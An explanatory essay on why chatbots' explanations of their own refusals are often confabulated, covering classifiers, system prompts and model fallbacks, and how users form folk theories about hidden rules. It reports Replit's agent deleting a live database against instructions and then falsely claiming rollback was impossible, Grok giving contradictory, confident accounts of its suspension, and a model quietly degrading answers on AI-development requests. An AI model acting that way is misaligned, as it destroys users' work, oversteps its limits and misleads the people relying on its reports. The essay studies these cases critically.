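# How users infer AI content rules from chatbots' made-up explanations

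## AI content rules and why users have to guess at them

Chatbots and image generators refuse some requests. A product's content rules are whatever determines what it will and won't produce, whether that is a written policy, a habit the model learned in training, an instruction, or a filter. Companies publish only some of these rules, and a refusal rarely identifies the rule behind it, so many users ask the chatbot why it refused. Its answer may have nothing to do with what stopped the request, but people use such answers to guess at the company's rules and share their guesses online.

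A user was making pencil sketches of foxes with ChatGPT when a content check withheld one picture out of four. The user asked why, and ChatGPT replied that it didn't know. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) report the exchange, which comes from a Reddit post, in *I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy*, a study of how people discuss blocked requests. ChatGPT's answer was unhelpful but very likely true. To see why, we can go through the things that could have blocked the picture and check whether ChatGPT had access to each.

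### What could have stopped the fox

A language model writes its reply from the text it receives, which consists of the company's instructions, the conversation so far, and any file or search result the product has fetched. The model can report what is in that text, but it can't report a decision made by another part of the product unless the text includes that decision.

The published usage policy lists what customers may not make, but it doesn't block anything by itself. A chatbot can often recite the policy quite well, because the model probably saw some version of it in training and, if it has web search, can fetch the current one. The policy's text still does little to explain a particular refusal. A ban on sexual or violent images doesn't obviously cover a pencil sketch of a fox, and a user who is told "this violates our content policy" can't tell what applied the policy or what it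 was applied to.

Some refusals are trained habits. Companies reward a model during training for declining certain requests until it declines them with no written rule in its input. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), the safety document for the image generator then built into ChatGPT, lists these refusals as one safeguard, since ChatGPT may decline to write the prompt that the image generator needs. Although the chatbot itself refuses in these cases, it can't look up the reason, because the habit is stored in the model's numerical weights, which it can't read the way it reads a sentence. Information Age reported that OpenAI trained its later model GPT-5 to tell users transparently why it refuses. Such training makes the model more likely to give an explanation, but the explanation may still be wrong. Researchers can test whether it is right. The fox request got past this safeguard, since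 ChatGPT did ask the image generator for the pictures.

The system prompt is the set of standing instructions that the company gives the model before the user's first message. The Decoder, a technology news site, published the one for DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT and found that it contained much of OpenAI's rulebook for images. The system prompt is the only layer of rules a chatbot can read word for word, so the chatbot could quote it to users unless the instructions forbid that. ChatGPT also rewrote users' requests before passing them on. According to OpenAI, the rewriting removed the names of public figures, made branded objects generic and filled in details about people. In early versions, it sometimes went too far and gave human characteristics to things that weren't human. A fox with a human body seems more likely to trigger a nudity filter than an ordinary fox. Nobody outside OpenAI can say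 whether that happened here, but ChatGPT could have shown the user the rewritten request.

That leaves the separate programs. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes safety classifiers as smaller automated AI systems that detect when someone asks the main model for something off limits, or when the main model produces it. DALL·E 3 had one set of classifiers for messages and another for finished images, plus lists of forbidden words. If a classifier had blocked the user's own words, all four sketches should have failed. Only one did, which suggests that the check on finished images blocked it, since the images come out differently each time. Google's *Responsible AI and usage guidelines for Imagen* similarly tells customers of Google's image generator that if they get fewer pictures than they requested, the filter blocked some of the output. This inference isn't certain for the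 fox, because ChatGPT may have written a different prompt for each sketch.

If the image check blocked the fox, the true explanation would be that a classifier's score crossed a threshold. OpenAI built its classifier for sexual content by joining an existing image-recognition network to a small model that predicts a safety score. To make it notice small offending areas, the developers pasted racy patches covering a fifth of the frame into 100,000 harmless pictures and trained it on the results. On one of OpenAI's own test sets, the final version flagged 10.4 percent of the harmless images, down from 22.3 percent for the first version. These are false positives, harmless requests that a safeguard blocks, and the fox was presumably one. The classifier outputs only a score, so an engineer reading the log would still have to guess what about the fox produced that score.

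OpenAI has since rebuilt these checks and kept them outside the chat model. For 4o image generation, OpenAI (2025) listed refusals by the chat model first. If the chat model agrees to help and calls the image tool, a second check can still block the prompt, and a final one can block the finished picture. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes an additional, separate reasoning model that monitors the image generator's inputs and outputs. OpenAI tested this system with prompts written to elicit forbidden pictures, and in the standard mode an automated grader judged that 685 images broke the rules. The prompt check flagged 529 of these and the image check 598. Together they caught 658, so both must have flagged 469, and even somebody with full access couldn't attribute those cases to a single layer.

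Claude's classifiers give more information about why a request was blocked. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a page for developers who build on Claude, when a classifier stops a request before the model has written anything, the developer's software receives an empty response, a one-sentence explanation, and a category such as "cyber" or "bio", though the category can be blank. When there is a category, it identifies at least the topic that caused the block, but the developer decides what to show the user. Other services get less information. Scenario, which offers image models from Google, OpenAI and others, tells customers in its *Content Policy & Copyright* that it cannot see why a provider rejected a particular prompt.

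The last possibility is a fallback, in which the product hands a flagged request to another, usually weaker, model. Nothing suggests this happened to the fox. DALL·E 3 had a similar mechanism, in which the system could resubmit a prompt when its picture was classified as racy, adding a hidden flag that steered the generator towards a tamer one. Anthropic uses fallbacks widely. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that flagged biology requests currently go to Claude Opus 5 and flagged offensive hacking requests to Opus 4.8, with a notice and a label naming the model that answered. It also warns that the classifiers check everything the model reads, including memory, files and search results, so text the user never typed can trigger the switch. A user who doesn't know this may spend a long time rewording an innocent message.

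In September 2025 OpenAI began testing a different arrangement that moved single messages on sensitive or emotional topics to another model. Willison (2025) quotes Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, saying that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked. The Decoder noted that the switch became obvious only to users who did ask. A chatbot can pass on a model's name if the product supplies it, but the router's decision to move a message is again made outside the chat model. Social media users have long suspected platforms of unannounced restrictions such as the "shadowban", in which a platform hides or demotes a user's posts without telling the user. A fallback to another model without notice would be a similar practice in a chatbot.

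### Folk theories

People who can't see a mechanism usually work out an account of it that is good enough to act on, which social scientists call a folk theory. The psychologists Susan Gelman and Cristine Legare, in their 2011 review *Concepts and Folk Theories*, treat folk theories as intuitive causal accounts that people construct to explain the world and intervene in it. Kempton (1986), in *Two Theories of Home Heat Control*, uses "folk" to mean that a group shares the theory and that people get it from everyday experience or from each other. "Theory" means that it uses abstractions that cover many similar situations, allow predictions and guide behavior.

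Kempton interviewed people in Michigan about heating their homes and compared their accounts with two years of automatic recordings from 26 houses in New Jersey. He found two theories of how a household thermostat works. In the feedback theory, the thermostat senses the temperature and switches the furnace on and off to hold it steady. In the valve theory, the dial works like a tap, and turning it further makes heat come out faster. Engineers consider the feedback theory roughly right and the valve theory wrong. Kempton estimated that 25 to 50 percent of Americans held the valve theory.

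One of them was Bill, a well-educated man in his thirties. Bill said he couldn't describe a thermostat technically, but when Kempton asked how it worked in relation to what he did with it, he immediately compared it to a gas pedal. If he was cold, he might turn the dial well past the temperature he wanted, to warm up quickly, and then turn it down again. In one of the New Jersey houses, somebody adjusted the thermostat at least hourly throughout the day, as you would expect of someone trying to balance heat coming in against heat leaking out. Kempton couldn't interview that household, and he acknowledged that the cause may have been a domestic quarrel about the temperature. He also thought the valve theory might serve people well in daily use.

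Folk theories can last even when they are wrong. *Accounting for Impact?* quotes Arie Rip, a scholar of science and technology, who observes that people base folk theories on some experience but don't necessarily check them systematically. He says the theories are robust because a group generally accepts them.

Bill's case differs from that of chatbot users in one important way. He had to make up the valve theory himself or get it from other people, because his thermostat came with no such explanation. A chatbot will produce a well-written theory of its own refusals on request, and a user could easily take it for inside information.

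### Confabulation

People do something similar. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often have no access to the causes of their own behavior and report a plausible cause instead. In one experiment, disguised as a consumer survey in a store, they laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked passers-by which was the best. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when asked for reasons, and nearly everyone said no when asked directly whether it could have had an effect.

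Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people answer such questions by drawing on shared ideas about what causes what, much as an onlooker would. The result is usually called confabulation, a term from neurology for when patients fill gaps in memory with events that never happened and believe in them. Applied to a chatbot, it means a plausible, sincere-sounding explanation that doesn't come from the real cause, whether or not the chatbot can believe anything. A language model can draw on its training text for such explanations, since that text contains a great deal about why companies refuse things.

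A thread on Google's developer forum, *Every image generation prompt to 2.0-flash-exp-image-generation*, includes an example from March 2025. A user sent one of Google's Gemini models a short image request involving a kettle. The model refused on the ground that someone could fill a kettle with boiling water and use it as a weapon. But the complaint in the thread was that the model rejected every image request as a policy violation, while accepting the prompt "hi". If that's right, the kettle was not the reason for the refusal.

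Nothing suggests that this explanation was a lie. A liar says something other than what they know or believe in order to deceive, and if the model had no access to the real cause of its refusal, it had nothing to conceal. A chatbot would be a better candidate for lying if its system prompt contained the operative rule and it gave a different reason on instruction. The explanation also differs from an ordinary factual error, such as naming the wrong capital city. Boiling water does scald people, and every statement about kettles in the refusal could be true, but the explanation would still be wrong about why the model refused. Checking the facts in a stated reason therefore won't expose a confabulation.

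A faithful explanation names what actually caused the output. In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) draws a related distinction between coherent explanations, whose steps follow from one another, and grounded ones, which correctly predict what will happen if somebody changes the supposed cause. A reader can judge coherence from the explanation alone but needs an experiment to check grounding. The kettle user had in effect run one by asking for other pictures, which also failed. The owner of the foxes was in a worse position to test the explanation. If an image filter blocks one harmless sketch in four at random, a user who removes the word "fur" and asks for one more sketch will succeed three times out of four, even though the word had nothing to do with the block. An invented explanation can also name the real cause by luck, and a user can't tell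 it from one that was based on that cause.

### What users can read instead

Users could read the rules instead of asking the chatbot. Gao and her colleagues read the policies of 14 generative AI tools from US companies, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Midjourney, which they collected between September and December 2024. Thirteen of the tools had rules for output, and ten had specific rules for what users type in. All but one covered four broad categories: harmful content, content that violates others' rights, misleading content, and sexual or violent content. All 14 banned users from getting around the restrictions. But the rules were scattered across 44 pages of terms of service, usage policies and help articles, and only CivitAI put all its rules about forbidden content in one dedicated policy.

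The policies explained much less about enforcement. Seven tools' policies mentioned automated detection and five mentioned human review, mostly without detail. Adobe promised only to "use available technologies, vendors, or processes" for Firefly. Gao and colleagues also found that none of the image services that blocked particular words published the list. Only five of the 14 tools clearly described any way to appeal short of legal action, and most of those appeals were for restricted accounts, which didn't help someone who had lost a single picture. DreamStudio came close to telling users to guess when it advised those with blurred images to try again with a different prompt.

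These policies are two years old, and some companies now explain more. OpenAI's *Why Was My ChatGPT Prompt Blocked?* still gives only broad reasons, such as content violations and security measures, which wouldn't have helped with the fox. Anthropic's help pages are much better. They name the areas its classifiers cover, explain what happens after a block and invite reports of mistakes, but they don't give the exact boundaries. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* says the company also considers "a range of account trust signals" but doesn't list them, so two people could type the same words and get different results. It adds that separate classifiers block attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning verbatim, but that questions like "why did you do that?" are still welcome. Users can therefore get an explanation but can't check it against the verbatim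 reasoning, although developers can display a summary of that reasoning.

People who have thought about this tend towards one of three views. One is that a chatbot's account of its own rules mostly misleads users, who would be better off without it because they come to believe in rules that don't exist and change their behavior to suit. Another is that rough theories are useful even when they are wrong, as the valve theory may have been for Bill, because they help people get their work done, and users who compare notes in large enough numbers may discover something the company hasn't disclosed. The third is that some rules should stay hidden, even if users guess wrongly about them, because an accurate account of a safeguard also helps people evade it. This view has already met resistance. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Fortune (2026) reported, researchers and developers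 objected to a passage in its system card revealing that the model would quietly weaken its answers to requests about cutting-edge AI development, so that a user could get a worse answer and never know. Anthropic now lists such requests among those that fall back visibly. The three views are partly compatible and differ largely over questions of fact: how often stated reasons name the real cause, whether users treat them as hints to test or as rules to obey, whether mistaken theories get corrected or just repeated as they spread, and whether openness about the rules helps honest users and outside critics more than it helps people trying to get around them.

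## The view that a chatbot's account of its own rules mostly misleads

In August 2025 the technology journalist Benj Edwards argued in an Ars Technica article, which Wired also ran, that it is a mistake to ask chatbots about their errors. The Verge made a similar case that month about chatbots' statements about themselves. Applied to content rules, the argument is that a chatbot's explanation of a refusal sounds like a first-hand account but is closer to a guess, so people who trust it will believe in rules that don't exist.

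The argument is that a model has only the text of the conversation to work from and stores no separate record of its reasons. When a user asks why it refused, it is in much the same position as a stranger reading the transcript. This is slightly too strong for trained refusals, because the model repeats much of the computation that led it to refuse when it rereads the request, and some trace of the cause could reach the explanation. Researchers have tried to measure how much does. But even full access to its own computation would not help the model explain a block by a separate filter, like the one that probably blocked the fox.

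The wording of the question also shapes the answer. In January 2026, after Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, had produced a sexualized image of two young girls, a user told it to write "a heartfelt apology note that explains what happened". Grok wrote that it deeply regretted a "failure in safeguards" and that xAI was reviewing the matter. Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* (2026) points out that other users asked for "a defiant non-apology" and got one. Similarly, a user who asks whether a refusal was political has already suggested an answer, which the chatbot may then give.

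Finally, people take a chatbot's words as statements from the company. NewsNation's *Musk’s AI chatbot Grok apologizes after generating sexualized image of young girls* mentioned that a user had requested the apology, but the headline still presented it as Grok's own. The Present Age's *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient* collects similar headlines from Reuters and Newsweek, notes that CNBC reported Grok was "urgently fixing" the problem, and objects that "when a chatbot generates text, that is not a corporate statement." The only reply Reuters had from xAI itself was an automatic message reading "Legacy Media Lies". People can make this mistake even more easily when a company puts a chatbot in charge of customer support, as the coding tool Cursor did before its bot invented a policy.

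### Grok explains its own suspension

X, the social network that Musk also owns, suspended Grok's account on Monday, August 11, 2025. Visitors to the account saw X's standard notice that it suspends accounts that violate its rules. According to users cited by Gizmodo (2025), Grok was back in less than thirty minutes, and people began asking it what had happened.

Gizmodo found that Grok gave three incompatible answers about its suspension from X. One was that it had been suspended for "inappropriate posts", which xAI had since removed, another was that X had acted after Grok stated that Israel and the United States were committing genocide in Gaza, and the third was that there had been no suspension. Al-Sibai's *Grok Offers Bizarre Explanations for Why It Was Deactivated* reports that Grok called screenshots of the suspended account fabricated and argued that it couldn't reply if its account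 were suspended. The argument is coherent, but Grok's ability to reply showed only that the suspension was over.

Hürriyet Daily News' *Chatbot Grok stirs confusion over suspension after Gaza claims* reports that Grok later blamed technical bugs and wrong answers that users had flagged. It also quotes Grok's most detailed explanation, which it gave to a reporter from the news agency AFP. Grok said that a July update had loosened its filters and pushed it to speak bluntly about Gaza, which had triggered flags for hate speech. "Musk and xAI are censoring me," it added. The New Arab's *Grok suspended on X over posts accusing Israel of Gaza genocide* (2025) quotes a post that soon disappeared, in which Grok blamed coordinated complaints from pro-Israel groups and cited "X logs" as evidence. Nothing in the coverage suggests that Grok could read such logs.

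Mediaite's *Grok Rips Elon Musk's Leadership of AI* describes Musk's reply to the post about Gaza: "It was just a dumb error. Grok doesn't actually know why it was suspended." Grok later used the phrase "dumb error" in an account of events in which Musk had made the error and then restored Grok.

X and xAI gave no official explanation, so nobody outside the companies can say which story, if any, was right. Musk had an obvious interest in playing the matter down, and "a dumb error" doesn't explain much. Even if he was right that Grok didn't know the cause, the Gaza posts may still have been the cause. Al-Sibai called that explanation plausible, but couldn't find the original post and thought it odd that X would suspend its own chatbot for saying what millions of its users say every day. Grok's answers contradicted each other, so most of them must have been wrong, yet they all sounded about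 equally confident.

Users posted screenshots of the answers, and news outlets turned several of them into reports of what had happened:

| Outlet | What it told readers | Where the claim came from |
|---|---|---|
| The New Arab | The headline gave the Gaza posts as the cause | Grok's replies to users |
| South China Morning Post's *Musk’s Grok AI suspended from X after Gaza ‘genocide’ claims* | A line under the headline said an update had loosened Grok's filters and led to hate-speech flags | Grok's reply to AFP |
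| NDTV's *Elon Musk's Grok Account Briefly Suspended On X* | A caption said Grok had "clarified" that the screenshot was old and the claim false | Grok's denial |

The South China Morning Post ran its line above an AFP text saying that nobody had given an official explanation. The NDTV caption contradicted its own article, which reported that the suspension had happened. The Daily Beast blamed hate speech in its headline. Mediaite's *Elon Musk’s Chatbot Grok Says It Was Suspended* more carefully attributed the Gaza explanation to Grok, but that explanation still became the headline of a story that had begun as a report of a mysterious suspension.

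The Hill's *Grok account briefly suspended on X* (2025) asked Grok why it had been suspended and quoted the reply as a "statement". This time Grok answered that the reason was unclear, that there was no official word, and that "Grok itself", in posts since deleted, had attributed the suspension to its comments about Gaza. This was probably the most accurate answer Grok gave, but anyone reading X could have written it.

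An account suspension differs from a refusal, but here too the decision came from a part of the company that the model couldn't see into. People who believed Grok could have concluded that X punishes a particular opinion about Gaza, or that organized complaints are enough to silence an account. Either might be true, but Grok's explanation wasn't evidence for it.

### Replit and the database that could be restored

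The Replit case is easier to judge because somebody tested the chatbot's claim. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an app with Replit's AI agent. The agent deleted a live database with records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies, although Lemkin had told it to stop making changes. It then told him that it had destroyed every version of the database and that Replit's rollback feature couldn't restore databases. "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work," Lemkin wrote in a post that LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025) reproduces.

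He could have learned this from Replit's quick-start guide, which The Stack (2025) found already said that a rollback reverses database changes. Replit's current page on *Checkpoints and rollbacks* also lists database contents among the things each checkpoint saves. According to Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, the agent didn't have access to the proper internal documents. That is enough to explain why it confidently made a false claim, though SaaStr describes the claim as deception.

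The agent's account of the deletion was better in one respect, because it named the command it had run, which it could presumably read in its own working record. But it also said it had "panicked" when database queries came back empty, a claim no record of commands could confirm. SaaStr still used the panic, in quotation marks, to explain why the agent ran the destructive commands. The Stack notes that Lemkin didn't publish his exact prompts or the full sequence of events, so outsiders can't tell how far his questions invited a confession.

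Lemkin later told Fortune (2025) that he should have challenged the agent's claim. He could have tested it by trying the rollback, but when a filter blocks a user's picture, the user has no equally direct way to test the chatbot's explanation.

### Why chatbots keep offering reasons

Users' preferences probably discourage companies from training chatbots to say "I don't know why" more often, even if the explanations chatbots give instead are unreliable. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, studied votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people type a prompt, read answers from two models, and pick the better one or declare a tie. He kept the 49,938 comparisons that consisted of a single prompt and two answers. After labeling 3,500 answers by hand, he trained a program to sort the rest into ordinary answers, refusals on ethical grounds, refusals for lack of ability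 or information, and two kinds of answer with a disclaimer. The program matched his labels on 88 percent of the answers held back for testing.

Ordinary answers won 36 percent of their comparisons, technical refusals 16 percent and ethical refusals 8 percent. Ethical refusals won only 4 percent of their comparisons with ordinary answers. Among ethical refusals, an increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with a win rate 9 percentage points higher, and the same increase in similarity to the user's prompt with one 1.6 points higher. A refusal that discussed the request at some length therefore tended to beat a bare "I can't help with that".

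This is only indirect evidence that people like explanations. Pasch used length and similarity as rough signs of a more detailed, relevant refusal, and left explicit explanations to future work. Longer answers also did better across the whole dataset, by about 8 points per standard deviation of length, so voters may just have liked longer text. Even so, a company that trains a model on votes like these will reward it for saying more when it refuses, though the voters had no way to check whether the additional text was true.

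There may also be an incentive to give the wrong kind of reason. Pasch's program had only the prompt and the answer, so it sorted refusals by the reason they appeared to give. A refusal that cited inability, when the model had in fact been trained to decline, could therefore count as technical, and technical refusals lost fewer votes than the others. We can't be sure that the stated reason made the difference, because people had asked for different things in the two groups.

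### When the stated reason is right

Chatbots sometimes give the right reason, and they don't need special insight into themselves to do it. Companies train some models on their written rules. OpenAI, for example, has trained reasoning models to recall its safety rules and apply them before answering. If somebody asks for working malware and the chatbot replies that the rules forbid malware, it is very likely right. Nisbett and Wilson likewise allowed that people's explanations can be accurate when the plausible cause happens to be the real one.

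A model can also be right about a rule because it can read its text. In February 2025, users read an instruction in Grok's system prompt to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation, and Fortune (2025) reported that xAI confirmed the instruction. Replit applied the same principle when it made its agent search the documentation. That should help the agent answer questions about rollbacks correctly, though it wouldn't reveal whether the agent had panicked.

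Defenders of this view need to show that chatbots' reasons are unreliable in the cases where people ask for them, since chatbots don't always make their reasons up. Few users are puzzled when a chatbot declines to write malware, but they are puzzled by cases like those involving foxes and kettles, where the written policy is a poor guide to what happened. Such cases may be common. In Pasch's data, OpenAI's moderation tool, which checks text for categories such as violence and hate, left 70 percent of the prompts that drew ethical refusals unflagged. These included lighthearted jokes and questions about cheating in video games. But the tool doesn't cover every rule a company might have, so some of those refusals may have followed a written policy.

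Defenders also need to show that a wrong reason leaves people worse off than no reason. Lemkin's experience gives them some support, since the agent's false claim nearly discouraged him from trying a rollback that worked. But a user who gets a refusal with no explanation will also guess at the reason, and may guess worse than the chatbot. If chatbots named the real cause nine times out of ten, most people would do well to listen to them, even if the chatbots inferred every answer from the published rules.

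## The view that rough theories are useful even when they are wrong

Bill, who treated his thermostat like a gas pedal, was wrong about how it worked, but that may not have hurt him. Quartz's *Facebook’s news feed algorithm is so mysterious, users are developing “folk theories”* notes, in retelling Kempton's study, that people with the valve theory sometimes managed their thermostats better than people with the feedback theory, and even used less energy. A warm house loses heat faster than a cool one, so the furnace has to run more to keep it warm. Someone with the valve theory correctly expects a higher setting to burn more fuel, even though turning the dial far past the target doesn't make an ordinary furnace warm the room any sooner.

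Much of the research on folk theories in human-computer interaction, the field that studies how people use computers, similarly focuses on what a theory lets people do and often leaves open whether it is true. DeVito, Birnholtz and colleagues, in *How People Form Folk Theories of Social Media Feeds* (2018), call a folk theory "good enough" if it helps the person who holds it achieve their goals. On this view, someone with a mistaken theory of why ChatGPT refuses requests may still get more of them through than someone with no theory. Most of the evidence comes from social media, where people have been guessing at hidden rules for much longer than with chatbots.

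### Facebook's News Feed

An algorithm selects which of their friends' posts Facebook users see in their News Feed. Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]*, interviewed 40 users, chosen to roughly match the US population, and found that 25 of them didn't know this. The researchers then showed each participant all their friends' posts alongside the ones the feed had included. Some of the 25 realized that when a friend's posts were missing, they had assumed the friend had stopped posting, left Facebook, or decided not to share things with them. One said, "I always assumed that I wasn't really that close to that person."

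This is probably the best argument for having a rough theory. People who didn't know about the filter still theorized about the missing posts, and they blamed their friends. Learning that a filter existed was enough to correct this, even though nobody explained how it worked. When the researchers wrote to the participants two to six months later, 21 of the 30 who replied said they had begun trying to influence what they saw. Some "liked" posts more selectively, and others visited a friend's page so that the friend would reappear in their feed. The study relied on participants' own reports and didn't check whether these tactics worked.

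Eslami and colleagues also mention earlier research on some users who blocked new mothers because they assumed that these women posted too many baby pictures. The pictures were actually common in the feed because other users liked them. Blocking the mothers presumably got rid of baby pictures, so the theory succeeded by the "good enough" standard. But the users blamed the wrong people and lost whatever else the mothers posted.

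Emilee Rader and Rebecca Gray analyzed open-ended survey answers in the same year and found that most of their respondents, unlike those 25 participants, knew Facebook left posts out. The respondents explained this in many different ways. Rader and Gray pointed out that such beliefs can affect the system itself, because the algorithm uses people's behavior as input. For example, a user who believes the feed is hiding a friend's posts may visit the friend's page every day, which gives Facebook new data about that friendship.

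In *First I “like” it, then I hide it* (2016), Eslami and her colleagues described ten folk theories from interviews with 40 Facebook users. According to the "personal engagement" theory, people see more of the friends they interact with. The "format" theory held that plain text reaches more people than text with a photo. Vaguer theories included the "Eye of Providence", which held that Facebook was perceptive, powerful and ultimately unknowable, and some participants' belief that it chose posts partly at random.

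The researchers then asked participants how they would do tasks such as getting a cousin's story to appear in the feed. Quartz reports that participants drew on only two of the ten theories: personal engagement, and the "control panel" theory that a user's own settings determine what appears. Eight of the 40 couldn't think of anything to try. Joho the Blog's *[liveblog][PAIR] Karrie Karahalios* (2017), notes from a talk by one of the researchers, explains that those two theories were useful because people could act on them. The Eye of Providence theory may describe Facebook fairly, but it doesn't give users a way to make a cousin's story appear. A theory is therefore useful when it names something the user can change, which even a true theory may not do.

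DeVito and other colleagues drew a related distinction in a 2017 study of tweets about a report that Twitter would abandon its chronological timeline. Operational theories are about the particular criteria an algorithm uses, while abstract theories are about its general effects. The abstract theory that the algorithm shows whatever Twitter wants people to see, for example, is consistent with any timeline. It may help someone decide whether to stay on Twitter, but not what to post.

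For the 2018 study, DeVito and colleagues interviewed 28 people aged 19 to 25 and had them arrange cards to show what they thought decided who saw their posts. One was a student who had recently moved from India and wanted friends at home to see what life in the United States was like, but the student's photos got little attention. While searching Instagram for a soccer tournament, the student noticed that the results seemed to depend on hashtags, and concluded that hashtags were the main factor in who saw a post. After that the photos got more attention, including from the intended audience. Hashtags may have been the main factor, or they may only have helped people find the photos by searching, but the student would have done the same thing either way.

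### Theories about removed posts

A removed post resembles a chatbot's refusal more than a missing post does, because the user tried to do something specific and the company stopped it. For a 2018 study, Sarah Myers West surveyed people whose posts had been removed and found that they also had folk theories, such as the suspicion that other users had reported them. Nadia Karizat and colleagues (2021) studied TikTok users who believed that the platform suppressed posts connected with marginalized identities, and who changed their behavior to resist it.

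For *Content Moderation Folk Theories And Perceptions of Platform Spirit* (2023), Mayworm, DeVito and colleagues interviewed 24 people from racial, ethnic, gender or sexual minorities. All had lost a post or account within the past year for reasons they disagreed with. Facebook had removed one transgender man's surgery photos as nudity, although its guidelines explicitly allowed such photos. He inferred that the algorithm couldn't distinguish them from other topless pictures. A woman lost a swimsuit selfie on Instagram while swimwear advertisements stayed up, and she concluded that Instagram tolerates "lewd" pictures when they make money for a company. Another woman, whose post about Black Lives Matter disappeared after hostile comments, decided that Instagram automatically removes anything that enough people report.

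The participants generally trusted these theories more than the published guidelines. They most often responded by using slang, abbreviations or deliberate misspellings to disguise words they thought would trigger a removal. One participant admitted that the euphemisms might confuse some of the people they were meant for. The man with the surgery photos stopped posting them, and the woman who suspected mass reporting stopped posting on Instagram altogether. It is hard to call these theories useful to the people who held them, since the man avoided further removals by giving up something the rules allowed.

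Mayworm and colleagues nevertheless argue that folk theories don't need to be true to be valuable. People can recognize that a platform treats them badly without knowing how its software works, and when many members of a community have theories about the same feature, the company has reason to examine it. In the study's best example, Instagram removed a nonbinary participant's topless selfie, and the participant theorized that its nudity policy discriminated against people who aren't cisgender men. The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews moderation decisions by Instagram's owner, Meta, later overturned the removal of two posts by trans and nonbinary users. It also recommended that Meta clarify the policy so that it wouldn't impose conventional assumptions about sex and bodies on these users. Mayworm and colleagues regard the board's response as confirmation of the participant's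 theory. It supports the main complaint, but not the participant's further claim that cisgender, heterosexual and white people had written the policy.

The argument is convincing as a case for using rough theories to decide where to look. But Mayworm and colleagues also say that the existence of such theories is enough to prove that platforms fail these users, and that the theories' accuracy matters less. That doesn't follow from these interviews. The researchers recruited people who already disagreed with a removal, and there would be some such people even if a platform made mistakes at the same rate for everybody. Accuracy also matters when someone tries to fix the problem. Instagram should change how it handles reports if hostile users got the Black Lives Matter post removed by reporting it, but that change would accomplish nothing if a classifier misread the post.

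### When a wrong mechanism gives right predictions

These interview studies couldn't measure how well false theories work, because the researchers didn't have access to the real algorithms. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by creating their own 25 algorithms. Each of their 1,250 participants looked at political posts ranked by one of the algorithms, practiced with feedback, and then predicted which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher. Guessing would be right half the time. Participants also described how they thought the algorithm worked, so the researchers could compare the quality of each person's theory with the quality of their predictions.

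Most wrong theories were of little use for predicting what the algorithm would do. People whose theory was completely wrong predicted correctly 55 percent of the time, compared with 97.5 percent for people whose theory was completely right. But 8 percent of all participants predicted correctly at least 80 percent of the time with a theory that had little or nothing to do with the actual algorithm.

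Participants with wrong theories could still score well because the features they looked at happened to correlate with the real cause. One algorithm ranked posts only by likes, but many participants thought that retweets, replies or views counted too. This didn't affect their scores, because ranking the study's posts by any of those gave the same order as ranking them by likes. One participant scored 87 percent by putting the shorter post on top, when the algorithm used a formula of likes, retweets and views. Two others got near-perfect scores by ranking posts that were 15 to 17 days old lower, although their algorithm counted first-person pronouns.

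The theory about retweets would probably keep working on other posts, since popular posts tend to collect both likes and retweets. The theory about the age of posts would probably fail on the next batch, because there is no obvious reason posts of a certain age should contain fewer pronouns. A person using a theory can't easily tell whether it will keep working, since both kinds produce a run of correct predictions.

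Another problem is that a theory can predict an outcome well without showing how to change it. Suppose someone has correctly predicted dozens of rankings from retweets, and then asks friends to retweet their own post. If the algorithm uses only likes, the retweets will help only if they bring in likes. Popowski and colleagues leave to future research whether people can alter a post to get it ranked higher, which is much closer to what a refused user wants to know. If an image generator blocks pictures with a lot of bare skin, a user might conclude that it bans beaches and be right about most beach prompts. Deleting the word "beach" will help if the next picture has people in coats, but not if they are still in swimsuits.

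The experiment also suggests which mistakes people make. Among participants whose algorithm did not use likes, views or other engagement, 44 percent thought that it did, presumably because people associate those numbers with social media. When a practice question contradicted a simple theory, at least 50 participants said they had added factors to it. One ended up with views, retweets, the date, and whether the post was about Trump or Biden, without saying how these combined. Such a theory is difficult to refute or to use for predictions.

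Popowski's participants had immediate feedback and an algorithm that stayed the same, two advantages that ordinary users lack. DeVito (2021) points out that a theory can stop working because platforms change without notice. This also applies to chatbots, so advice about wording prompts for DALL·E 3 may be useless for the image system OpenAI has since built.

Feedback is also scarce when following a theory means avoiding something. The student from India tested the hashtag theory with every photo posted with hashtags, and would presumably have noticed if nobody had looked. But when someone stops using a word because they think it triggers a filter, their posts stay up whether or not the word was harmless. They can keep believing a wrong theory indefinitely, and may well regard it as a success. Many theories about refusals seem likely to be of this kind, because a person who has just been refused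 usually wants to know what to leave out.

### Suspicions that users can't settle

Shadowbanning is an extreme case of missing feedback, since by definition the platform doesn't tell the user. *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (Ibrahim and Girmay, 2026) cites a US survey on how people diagnosed their own shadowbans. The most common sign, which 44 percent relied on, was a drop in engagement, though engagement also drops when a post is boring. Almost as many checked whether a second account could see their posts.

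In 2022, Laura Savolainen described the belief in shadowbanning as "algorithmic folklore" that users can't prove but nobody can simply dismiss. Platforms do quietly demote some posts without removing them, so the suspicion is reasonable in general even if it is wrong in a given case. An outside audit doesn't settle whether an individual user's posts were demoted. Ibrahim and Girmay found no moderate or large suppression of either side in the political accounts they followed, but they don't claim to have ruled out the demotion of a particular video.

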